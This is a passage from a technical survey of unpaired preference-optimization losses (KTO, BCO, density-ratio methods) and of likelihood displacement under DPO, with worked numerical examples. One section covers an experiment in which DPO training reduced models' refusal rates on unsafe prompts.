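$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,[1 - \sigma(u)] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,[1 - \sigma(-u)] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

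KTO's constants only loosely resemble loss aversion. In prospect theory, $\lambda$ applies to anything below the reference point, but in KTO the constants depend on the label, so a desirable answer below $z_0$ still gets $\lambda_D$. The two agree only once training has moved every desirable answer above the reference point and every undesirable one below it. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest trying a larger $\lambda_D$ below the reference point in future work.

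### Estimating the reference point

Computing $z_0$ exactly would mean sampling many answers from the model at every step, which is slow. KTO takes a shortcut with the answers already in the batch. It pairs each prompt with the next example's answer, averages the implicit rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

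where the last prompt gets the first answer. If four mismatched pairs have rewards of −6, 2, −3 and −1, the average is −2 and the estimate is 0.

The estimate is biased because the true $z_0$ is an average over answers the model would write to this prompt, while the estimate uses answers taken from other examples. It might pair a question about taxes with a recipe, which the model would almost never write in reply. Cutting off negative values reduces variance but adds an upward bias. The estimate can also be biased downward if the model learns to give undesirable text less probability whatever the prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid using the correctly matched answers because people often selected them for being especially good or bad, so their rewards are unusually large. Every example in the batch also shares one estimate, whereas $Z(x)$ differs between prompts, so the cancellation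 above is only approximate.

The KTO paper defends the bias in its reference point by arguing that people's reference points are also biased toward whatever they have seen recently. This supports the analogy with human judgment, but it isn't evidence that the resulting gradients are good.

The estimate is unnecessary in one common case. If developers have already fine-tuned the model on the same answers that KTO treats as desirable, and use that fine-tuned model as the reference, $\hat z_0$ quickly approaches zero, so they can set it to zero and save a forward pass. Otherwise, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise estimating it. In their tests, fixing it at zero lowered scores by about four points on each of two reasoning benchmarks.

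### The weight on each example

Training treats $z_0$ as a constant, so only $r$ contributes to the gradient. The derivative of $\sigma(u)$ is $\sigma(u)[1-\sigma(u)]$, and $u$ changes by $\beta$ for each unit of log-probability. The weight on an example is therefore

$$w = \lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\,[1 - \sigma(u)]$$

with $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ in place of $\lambda$. It pushes a desirable answer up and an undesirable one down.

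The weight peaks at $\lambda\beta/4$ when $u$ is zero and shrinks in both directions. Desirable answers get almost no weight if the model already favors them (large positive $u$) or if they are hard (large negative $u$). With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is above half its peak only when the implicit reward is within about 18 of the reference point.

The pair from the first section shows how this differs from DPO. Training had lowered the chosen response's log-probability by 10 and the rejected one's by 40, so DPO gives each a weight of 0.0047. If $z_0$ is 0 and both constants are 1, KTO gives the chosen response a weight of 0.0197 and the rejected one 0.0018. The chosen response's weight is about 11 times as large, so KTO pushes that response back up much harder than it pushes the rejected one down.

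This protection works only for moderate falls in a good answer's probability. If the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 60, its weight would be 0.00025, a hundredth of its starting value, and KTO would do little to reverse the fall. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that too high a learning rate makes the implicit rewards of desirable and undesirable examples fall together, which is likelihood displacement under a different loss.

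### BCO and the log-sigmoid

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, propose BCO, which treats the same data as a classification problem and trains the model's implicit reward to predict whether an answer got a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$ for a desirable answer and $-\log\sigma(-u)$ for an undesirable one, where $u$ is now $\beta r - \delta$ and $\delta$ is a baseline called the reward shift.

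Taking the logarithm removes one factor from the gradient. The weight on an undesirable example becomes $\beta\,\sigma(u)$, which approaches $\beta$ when the model strongly favors the bad answer, while KTO's weight approaches zero. The table compares the two weights for an undesirable example with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$. For a desirable example, the signs of $u$ are reversed.

| $u$ | Implicit reward relative to the baseline | KTO weight | BCO weight |
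|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −60 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| −3 | −30 | 0.0045 | 0.0047 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 3 | +30 | 0.0045 | 0.095 |
| 6 | +60 | 0.00025 | 0.0998 |

KTO and BCO give easy examples almost the same weight, but at $u = 3$, where the model favors an answer labeled bad, BCO's weight is 21 times KTO's. Like BCO, DPO uses a log-sigmoid, so it also keeps nearly full weight on pairs where the model strongly favors the worse answer.

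Jung and colleagues justify BCO by showing that its loss is always larger than DPO's on the same pair. Write $a$ for the chosen response's reward and $b$ for the negative of the rejected one's. DPO's loss is $\log(1 + e^{-a-b})$, and the classification loss is

$$\log\big[(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})\big] = \log\big(1 + e^{-a-b} + e^{-a} + e^{-b}\big)$$

so driving the classification loss toward zero also drives DPO's toward zero. The converse fails, because DPO's loss can be small while one of the extra terms is large. For the pair above, DPO's loss is 0.049 and the classification loss without a shift is 1.33. Jung and colleagues reduce the gap by setting $\delta$ halfway between the average reward of the desirable examples and that of the undesirable ones, which brings the loss for this pair down to 0.40.

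With $\delta$ at the midpoint of the pair, $u$ is 1.5 for the chosen response and −1.5 for the rejected one, so both get a weight of 0.018 and the weight ratio returns to 1. As a side effect of the shift, BCO's weights, like DPO's, would not change if the rewards of all answers fell by the same amount, because $\delta$ would fall with them. KTO's reference point, by contrast, cannot go below zero, so it does not fall with the rewards.

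BCO has a second weight, which corrects for differences between the prompts in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down sets. A model that writes well and codes badly will get thumbs-ups on writing prompts and thumbs-downs on coding prompts, and might learn that answers are bad because they are about coding. Jung and colleagues train a small classifier to estimate the probability that a prompt came from the thumbs-up set, then multiply each undesirable example's loss by the odds. A prompt with a probability of 0.2 gets a factor of 0.25, and one with 0.8 gets a factor of 4. When StableLM-2-1.6B was trained with the plain classification loss, its answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 12.2% of the time. Adding the shift alone raised this to 13.8%, adding the prompt correction alone raised it to 14.8%, and adding both raised it to 16.2%.

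In the same experiments, KTO raised the win rate on a dialogue dataset by only about half as much as DPO did, and it failed to improve StableLM in two of three tests on unpaired data. But Jung and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for every method, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at five times that rate. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's curve with a log-sigmoid, scores on two reasoning benchmarks fell by 9 and 11 points, but neither comparison shows which curve is better.

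### Mislabeled examples

Suppose someone marks a good answer as undesirable, and the rest of the data teaches the model to favor it. At $u = 3$, BCO pushes the answer down with almost its maximum weight, while KTO's weight has fallen to 18% of its peak, so the wrong label does less harm under KTO. But each loss gives the same weight to an answer that really is bad if the model favors it just as strongly. BCO would keep correcting that answer, and KTO mostly wouldn't.

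Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and recommend a lower $\beta$ and more epochs. At $\beta = 0.01$, the same answer has $u = 0.3$ and keeps 98% of its peak weight. The lower $\beta$ also removes most of the protection against wrong labels, since both the underfitting and the protection come from reducing the weight of examples like this one.

The protection against wrong labels is absent at the start of training. The model is then identical to its reference, so $u$ is zero for every example, and right and wrong labels get the same weight. Wrong labels can get a different weight only after the model has learned enough from the other examples.

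Errors that run through the whole dataset may never stand out. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write like a particular user, labeling that user's texts desirable and other people's undesirable. Much of the text labeled undesirable was good writing of the right kind. On five writing tasks, KTO and BCO mostly did worse than fine-tuning on the user's own texts, and KTO scored below BCO on all five. KTO's tolerance for noise would suggest the opposite ranking, although both methods again used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

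Ma and colleagues correct for the overlap by subtracting a fraction $\alpha$ of the loss that the user's own texts would incur if they were labeled undesirable. In terms of weights, a desirable example gets

$$\beta\left[\sigma(-u) + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\sigma(u)\right]$$

while the correction is active. The weight no longer vanishes when the model has learned the example, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it is simply $\beta$ throughout. This version had the best score on nine of the ten measures reported for the five tasks.

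### Choosing the two constants

The rule from the first section keeps $\lambda_D n_D / \lambda_U n_U$ between 1 and 1.5. With 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, $\lambda_U = 1$, $\lambda_D = 12$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each desirable example starts with a weight of 0.3 and each undesirable one with 0.025. The total weights are 300 and 250, a ratio of 1.2. Because each desirable example counts twelve times as much as an undesirable one, a wrong label among the desirable examples does twelve times as much damage.

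The range comes from experiments, not a derivation. When Ethayarajh and colleagues made a mixture of three human-feedback datasets unbalanced, a ratio of 4:3 worked best whether desirable or undesirable answers were in the minority. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written answers scored by GPT-4, the best ratio was 1:1. The rule sets the balance only at the start of training. If desirable answers later sit at $u = -1$ and undesirable ones at $u = -4$, as in the pair above, a ratio that started at 1.2 becomes about 13.

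These settings do not reflect human loss aversion. The defaults, $\lambda_D = \lambda_U = 1$, weight gains and losses equally, and the recommended range runs from equal weight to more weight on good examples. Using the human loss-aversion coefficient would set $\lambda_U = 2.25$, which gives a ratio of 0.44 on balanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues think good examples matter more because most benchmarks reward producing good outputs more than avoiding bad ones. They suggest that giving bad examples more weight may work better where avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxicity, but they report no experiment on this.

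### KTO's case on contradictory labels

Annotators often disagree, and Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a theorem on why KTO might cope better than DPO when they do. A prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. A share $p$ of annotators, more than half, prefers A, and the rest prefer B. The DPO loss is then lowest when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

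If B is likely enough relative to A under the reference model, the trained model still gives B the higher probability, even though most people prefer A. With $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this happens when B is more than 58 times as likely as A under the reference model. That is a log-probability gap of about 4, which is small for whole answers.

KTO turns each preference into one desirable and one undesirable example. Answer A is desirable in a fraction $p$ of its appearances and undesirable in the rest, so the net push on it is proportional to $p\lambda_D - (1-p)\lambda_U$. When $\lambda_D = \lambda_U$, this is positive, and the push on B is negative by the same reasoning. Every KTO update therefore makes A more likely relative to B.

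The theorem assumes equal constants, a reference point that stays fixed during the update, and only two possible answers. It also compares DPO's final state with the direction of KTO's updates. DPO also moves toward A at first, but stops once the implicit rewards match the 60–40 split, whereas KTO continues until A has all the probability. Which is better depends on the source of the disagreement. Following the majority is right if 40% of the labels are mistakes. If 40% of people really want B, DPO's compromise with the reference model is defensible, and Ethayarajh and colleagues note that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

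Matching human loss aversion would mean setting $\lambda_D = 1$ and $\lambda_U = 2.25$. Under the same formula, the net push on A is then negative unless the majority exceeds 69%. A real model has other answers available, so with a smaller majority the loss would push down both A and B.

### Density-ratio losses

Another group of losses is designed to make the model's answers match the distribution of good answers, $p^+$, rather than to maximize a reward. These losses compare $p^+$ with the distribution of bad answers, $p^-$. Statisticians can estimate the ratio of two distributions without estimating either one, for example by training a classifier to tell their samples apart. DIL (direct imitation learning) applies several such estimators to preference pairs. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) does the same for unpaired data with a method called DDRO.

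DDRO assumes that the reference model is a mixture of the two distributions,

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = t\,p^+ + (1-t)\,p^-$$

with the same share $t$ of good answers for every prompt. Under this assumption, $p^+$ is what one would get by sampling from the reference model and keeping only the good answers. Imitating such filtered samples would lead to the same place, so the bad examples can only make learning more efficient. The assumption also requires on-policy data and equally hard prompts. Higuchi and Suzuki trained Pythia and LLaMA models on a dataset of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, which does not fit it, though DDRO still matched or beat KTO and BCO on four of five benchmarks.

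The next table gives the weights in terms of $z$, the implicit reward without $\beta$. Chen and colleagues derived the weights for DIL and DDRO. The DDRO weights assume $t = 1/2$ and no penalty for moving away from the reference model. The last column applies each formula to the chosen response that fell by 10. The rejected response, which fell by 40, has a weight below $10^{-17}$ in every row.

| Loss | Desirable weight | Undesirable weight | Desirable weight at $z = -10$ |
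|---|---|---|---|
| DIL-BCE | $\sigma(-z)$ | $\sigma(z)$ | about 1 |
| DIL-UKL | 1 | $e^{z}$ | 1 |
| DIL-LSIF | $e^{z}$ | $e^{2z}$ | 0.000045 |
| DDRO | 1 | $e^{z}/(2 - e^{z})$ | 1 |
| DDRO, stabilized | $e^{z}/(2 + e^{z})$ | $e^{z}/(4 - e^{z})$ | 0.000023 |
| RDRO | $1 - (1+\alpha)\,\sigma(z)$ | $(1-\alpha)\,\sigma(z)$ | about 1 |

DIL-BCE is BCO with $\beta = 1$, no shift and no prompt correction, although it comes from a different theory. DIL-UKL and DDRO give desirable answers a constant weight, as plain supervised fine-tuning does, and train against undesirable answers with a weight that shrinks as those answers become less likely. DIL-LSIF gives a desirable answer less weight as its probability falls, so scoring examples separately does not by itself prevent desirable answers from becoming less likely.

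DDRO's weight on undesirable examples explains why it is hard to train. The weight is 1 at the start, 3 when the answer has become 1.5 times as likely as under the reference model, and 199 at 1.99 times. It is infinite when the answer's probability has doubled, and the loss is undefined beyond that. A hundred-token answer reaches that point if each token becomes 0.7% more likely, which can easily happen while the model is imitating similar good answers.

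Higuchi and Suzuki saw sudden spikes in the gradient, so they passed each example's loss through a log-sigmoid. Applying the chain rule gives the stabilized row. The change removes the spikes, but the weight on desirable answers is no longer constant and almost vanishes for a good answer that has lost probability. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, point out that the change also removes DDRO's main theoretical guarantee, that the model converges to $p^+$ as the data grows.

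Their alternative, RDRO, estimates $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead of $p^-/p^+$. If a share $\alpha$ of the reference model's answers are good, this ratio cannot exceed $1/\alpha$, and both weights stay bounded. The weight on a good answer reaches zero when the answer is $1/\alpha$ times as likely as under the reference model. Beyond that point the weight is negative, and training lowers the answer's probability. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a good answer's probability can at most double, which is a tight limit compared with the changes of 10 or 100 in log-probability that DPO produces. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the limit disappears and RDRO becomes DIL-BCE.

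The convergence guarantees give little information about models of realistic size. DDRO's error bound is divided by the square of the smallest probability of any good answer, so if that answer has a log-probability of −100, the bound is multiplied by about $10^{87}$. RDRO's bound avoids this factor, but both bounds measure error as a squared difference in probability. A model that assigned such an answer zero probability would therefore have an error of only $10^{-87}$ on it.

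### Criticism of batch-based reference points

KTO, BCO and related losses depend on a baseline estimated during training from the available examples. Ma and colleagues argue that an average over the batch shifts toward the larger class when the data is unbalanced. Suppose desirable answers have an average reward of 2 and undesirable ones −2, with $\beta$ included. A baseline of 0 gives both classes the same BCO weight. With ten undesirable examples for each desirable one, the average over all examples is −1.64, and a typical desirable example then gets one-sixteenth the weight of an undesirable one. This difference in weight adds to the imbalance in numbers, and the rule for $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ doesn't account for it.

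BCO, as Jung and colleagues define it, should mostly avoid this problem because it averages the two classes separately and weights them equally. Small batches can still cause trouble. If one example in eleven is desirable, about one in twenty batches of 32 contains no desirable examples. Ma and colleagues keep a separate running average for each class and set the baseline halfway between the two. Without this baseline, and with 1.5 undesirable examples per desirable one, their method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for users with little data.

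Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, take the opposite approach and use the plain batch average. Diffusion language models refine a whole text in parallel, so developers have to estimate an answer's log-probability by repeated sampling, and KTO's mismatched pairs would add to the computation. Jindal and colleagues prove that among baselines shared by the whole batch, the batch average minimizes the variance that this sampling adds to the centered rewards. But adding any constant to the average gives the same variance, so the proof doesn't establish where the neutral point between good and bad answers should be. It also doesn't address class imbalance, under which a plain average drifts as Ma and colleagues describe.

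## Where the lost probability goes: small-scale experiments

When both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it. Most research on which responses gain probability uses small models, where researchers can follow individual tokens through training.

### Lowering one token

At each position, a language model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

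Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A to D, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and training lowers the log-probability of D. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits changes each of them by

$$\Delta z_i = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = D]$$

where the last term is 1 for D and 0 for the other tokens. D's logit falls by 0.98, while the logits of A, B and C rise by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.08. The step raises every other logit in proportion to the probability the token already has, so A pulls away from B and C. The table gives the resulting probabilities, along with those for two other updates.

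| Token | Start | Lower D | Lower A | DPO step, B over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.687 | 0.440 | 0.399 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.254 | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.054 | 0.095 | 0.053 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.005 |

The update lowers D's probability by only 0.015 but raises A's by 0.087. Most of A's gain comes from B and C, which the update did not target.

When a small step pushes down the target token, another token gains probability only if its own probability exceeds $\sum_j p_j^2 - p_{\text{target}}$. When the target is D, this threshold is 0.437, and only A exceeds it. When the target is A, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains. Pushing down a likely token therefore spreads probability across the other tokens, while pushing down an unlikely one concentrates it.

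### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this concentration the squeezing effect. They prove that when only the final layer changes, lowering one token's probability always raises the probability of the most likely of the others. The rest gain equally with it if the distribution is flat, but they lose probability if one token has nearly all of it.

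A 50-class toy model that favored classes 5 to 11 illustrates where the lost probability goes. Lowering the probability of class 11, the most likely one, moved probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10. Lowering a class whose probability was already about 0.00001 raised class 11 and reduced every other class, including 6, 9 and 10.

Off-policy rejected responses often resemble the very unlikely class, because the model would seldom have written them. DPO's weight starts out the same for every pair, however unlikely the rejected response is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, also identifies such "easy negatives" as a problem and argues that DPO's weight often doesn't shrink enough to suppress their gradient.

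Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in real models by training Pythia and Qwen1.5, at sizes from 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses that were not in the training data, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen and rejected responses, answers to other prompts, and random sentences. During supervised fine-tuning, responses similar to the chosen one gained probability at first and then lost it. During DPO, every kind of response they tracked eventually lost probability.

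The rates at which the responses lost probability show the effect of both halves of the DPO update, the push up on the chosen response and the push down on the rejected one. The chosen response lost probability more slowly than its rephrasings, which got no direct push up, and the rejected response lost it faster than its own rephrasings. Rephrasings of chosen responses also lost probability more slowly than rephrasings of rejected ones.

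The missing probability went to the model's top choices. Ren and Sutherland took the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the chosen response, then added these up. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. For a hundred-token response, this would raise the typical top token's probability from 0.32 to 0.53. Because the top token can change during training, the total does not track any fixed piece of text. Its rise means that the model became more certain of its next token, whether or not that token was a good one. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

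Responses also lost probability faster if the model had gone through more supervised fine-tuning before DPO. The squeezing explanation predicts this, since longer fine-tuning concentrates the model's distribution further. But fine-tuning also shrinks the chosen response's gradient relative to the rejected one's, which would have the same effect, so this result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

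### Why squeezing alone cannot lower the chosen token

The arithmetic above leaves out the upward half of the update. In the last column of the table, B is the chosen token and D is the rejected one. The changes to the logits are

$$\Delta z = (e_B - p) - (e_D - p) = e_B - e_D$$

where $p$ is the vector of probabilities and $e_B$ and $e_D$ are vectors with a 1 for that token and 0 elsewhere. The two copies of $p$ cancel, and with them the squeezing. B rises from 0.30 to 0.543, while A and C shrink by the same factor.

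This holds for any starting probabilities. If the logits can move freely, the log-probability of the chosen token changes at a rate proportional to $1 - p_c + p_r$, which is never negative. Razin and colleagues prove the same result for a model with a trainable final layer and a fixed internal state. They conclude that squeezing cannot fully explain likelihood displacement.

The cancellation depends on DPO's equal weights. If the rejected weight is larger, part of the squeezing remains. In the four-token example, a small step lowers B once the rejected weight is more than about six times the chosen weight. The weight ratio (chosen weight divided by rejected weight) is then below about 0.16, the lower end of the safe interval for this pair.

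Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation but argue that squeezing still dominates when the two contexts differ. The contexts usually do differ in full responses, because each response continues from its own prefix after the first token that differs. The push down on a later rejected token then has no matching push up in the same context, so squeezing can happen there. Squeezing describes where the probability goes in that context, but it can lower the chosen response's probability only through parameters that the chosen response's contexts also use.

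### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement occurs even with short responses and a single training example. Their prompts were questions about whether the model would make a certain statement, with one-token answers such as "Yes", "No" and "Never". After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts for each pair of answers. They discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step, to rule out unstable training as the cause.

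The best-known result is for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. When "Yes" was the chosen response and "No" the rejected one, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. This is the largest drop between any two training steps, not the change from start to finish. The next table adds the tokens whose probability had increased most since the start of DPO. Each increase is an average over the runs in which the token was among the top three. A leading space inside the quotation marks is part of the token.

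| Model and pair | Largest fall in chosen token | Notable gains by step 5 | Largest gains by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | "Yes" +0.87 | " Yes" +0.60, "Yes" +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B, "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" +0.40 | " No" +0.44, " no" +0.40 |
| Gemma-2B, "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | "Yes" +0.88 | "Yes" +0.71, " Yes" +0.19 |
| Gemma-2B, "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "No" +0.82, "Yeah" +0.13 in one run | "No" +0.84 |
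| Llama-3-8B, "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "Yes" +0.53 | " yes" +0.69, "yes" +0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B, "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Sure" +0.79, "No" +0.11 in one run | "Sure" +0.86 |

The large fall in the probability of Llama's "Yes" was benign because nearly all of the probability went to other spellings of the same word. The catastrophic cases, in which probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning, came from pairs of similar answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by an average of 0.40 after five steps, and "Yes" was among the biggest gainers in all eight stable runs.

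The harm was brief, however. By step 25, opposite-meaning tokens had dropped out of the top three for all six pairs, and OLMo had moved almost entirely to variants of "no". In four of the six cases, the chosen token was more likely after 100 steps than at the start. OLMo's probability for "Yes", for example, started at about 0.09, peaked at 0.96 and ended at 0.27. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the model before and after training, so these four cases show no displacement at step 100.

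Still, the early phase may be more relevant, since ordinary DPO runs rarely train on the same pair a hundred times. If training stops after a few updates, it could stop while the wrong answer is gaining probability.

The runs also show that some possible causes of the drop aren't necessary. The chosen token lost probability even with only one example, so conflict between examples isn't required. It also lost probability in models trained with IPO instead of DPO and in models without supervised fine-tuning. In Llama without supervised fine-tuning, the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.99 to almost zero.

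### How "No" over "Never" can raise "Yes"

This happens because of how a model computes its logits. It represents the prompt and the text so far as a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, and each token $i$ in its vocabulary has its own vector $W_i$, the unembedding. The logit of token $i$ is the inner product $\langle W_i, h \rangle$. Training changes both $h$ and the unembeddings, and every token's logit depends on $h$.

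For one pair of tokens, the DPO update moves $h$ in the direction $W_c - W_r$, so the logit of any token $i$ changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_i,\; W_c - W_r \rangle$$

Tokens gain probability when their unembeddings point in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, whether or not they resemble the chosen token. The subtraction can remove most of what the two tokens have in common, such as both being negative answers.

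Suppose unembeddings have two dimensions, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). The update direction is (1, 0) − (2, 1) = (−1, −1). A step of size 1 on $h$ changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −3 and +1. If their probabilities were 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, they become 0.42, 0.004 and 0.58. "No" is now 118 times as likely as "Never", up from 16 times, so the loss has fallen, but the model's most likely answer is now "Yes".

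The same thing can happen with real unembeddings, which have thousands of dimensions. Razin and colleagues split $W_c - W_r$ into a part along the chosen token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for all six pairs. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, it had length 3.14, while the parallel part had length 0.16, so the update was almost perpendicular to the unembedding of "No". Updates to the unembeddings themselves do push the chosen token's probability up, so the net change depends on which effect is larger.

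### The CHES score

Longer responses add another source of overlap, because each token has its own hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues treat all the hidden embeddings in this case as free parameters to avoid modeling the rest of the network. The chosen response's rate of change then includes a sum over all pairs of one chosen and one rejected token. Each term is the inner product of the two tokens' hidden embeddings times a coefficient between −2 and 2. A similar sum over pairs of chosen tokens has the opposite sign.

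The coefficients depend on the model's predictions, and on average more than 69% of them were positive across three models and two datasets. Setting them all to 1 gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_c, y_r) = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

Here $H_c$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score means more displacement. If $H_c = (3, 1)$ and $H_r = (4, 2)$, the score is $14 - 10 = 4$. If $H_r$ is instead $(1, -2)$, the score is $1 - 10 = -9$.

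The CHES formula resembles the condition for DPO to lower the probability of the chosen response, $\langle g_c, g_r \rangle > \lVert g_c \rVert^2$, with sums of hidden embeddings in place of gradients. CHES takes less compute because it needs only one forward pass over the dataset and no gradients.

To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback and from AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset. They took groups of 512 pairs centered on five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, displacement increased with each step up in CHES score in every model they plotted. Chosen responses gained probability in the low-scoring groups and lost a great deal in the high-scoring ones. The inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings did not predict displacement.

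CHES partly measures length. More than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings in Llama-3-8B were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms and raises the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. This dependence on length may help prediction, since longer responses tend to have larger gradients, but it would bias a filter toward keeping pairs with long chosen responses. A length-normalized version averages the hidden embeddings of each response instead of summing them.

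### Near-identical pairs

*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed a simpler measure of similarity, edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other. According to Razin and colleagues, *Smaug* showed in controlled settings that DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response when this distance is small. For example, two solutions to a math problem may differ in a single digit. All the text after that digit is the same, so such pairs have the shared endings that caused trouble in the GPT-2 sentiment task.

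Edit distance did not predict displacement on UltraFeedback. Chosen responses gained probability in almost every group ranked by edit distance, and the few decreases were small. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because UltraFeedback responses are mostly separate attempts at a prompt, so few pairs are likely to be near-copies. Two responses can also share little wording while producing similar hidden embeddings.

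Near-identical pairs are common in mathematics, where displacement is also more dangerous. Several groups, including Pal and colleagues, found that DPO tends to lower scores on math and reasoning benchmarks. Razin and colleagues regard this as catastrophic displacement because, when only a few answers are correct, almost any probability those answers lose goes to wrong ones.

### The refusal experiment

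Razin and colleagues then looked for displacement in a more realistic task by training Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Both models already refused most such requests. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, they sampled two responses from the model being trained. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. When both responses had the same label, they used a reward model to choose the preferred one.

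After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Because the data contained only unsafe prompts, the drop was not a tradeoff for helpfulness on ordinary requests.

The likely cause was that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO therefore trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and the chosen refusals lost probability. But the refusal rate fell both when training used only pairs of refusals and when it used only pairs of harmful answers. The second result is harder to explain, because harmful responses were losing probability in those pairs, and some of that probability might have been expected to go to refusals.

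The learning rate may have made the damage worse. Razin and colleagues tried five rates and chose the largest that left the loss lower after training than before. That rate was $5 \times 10^{-6}$, ten times the one Ren and Sutherland used for DPO. The experiment still shows that the loss can fall even when training does serious harm.

They compared three remedies:

- **Filtering.** Keeping the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell when they kept more.
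- **An NLL term.** Adding this to the loss on the full dataset also prevented the drop, but refusal rates rose less than with filtering.
- **Clearer pairs.** Refusals and harmful answers written by a variety of other models, with human labels, caused no displacement. Chosen responses gained probability.

Filtering may have done better partly because an NLL term raises the probability of every chosen response, including the harmful answers chosen in pairs without a refusal. Filtering mostly removes those pairs, but it also removes most of the training. The full training set had about 370 pairs, so the filtered one had about 18, less than one batch of 32. One epoch would be a single update, compared with about twelve on the full set. Less training could explain why refusals did not fall, but not why they rose.

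The third remedy is relevant to the advice to use on-policy data, because the pairs that caused the harm were on-policy and the clearer pairs that avoided it were off-policy. In this experiment, a clear difference between the two responses seems to have mattered more than their source, although training on the clearer pairs also used one-fifth the learning rate.

### Spillover from other prompts

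Single-prompt experiments leave out the effect of training on everything else. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared one gradient step on a single pair with one step on a whole dataset. With one pair, the chosen response gained probability and the rejected one lost it. The probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, even though it was not in the data.

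With many pairs, a single step lowered the probability of many of the chosen responses. This contradicts a theorem in the same paper, under which a response should become more likely whenever it wins more of its comparisons than the model predicts. Before training, the implicit rewards give every pair even odds, so any response that won its only comparison should become more likely. The theorem does not account for how updating one response affects another, and Kim and colleagues attribute the drops to similarities in meaning between responses to different prompts.

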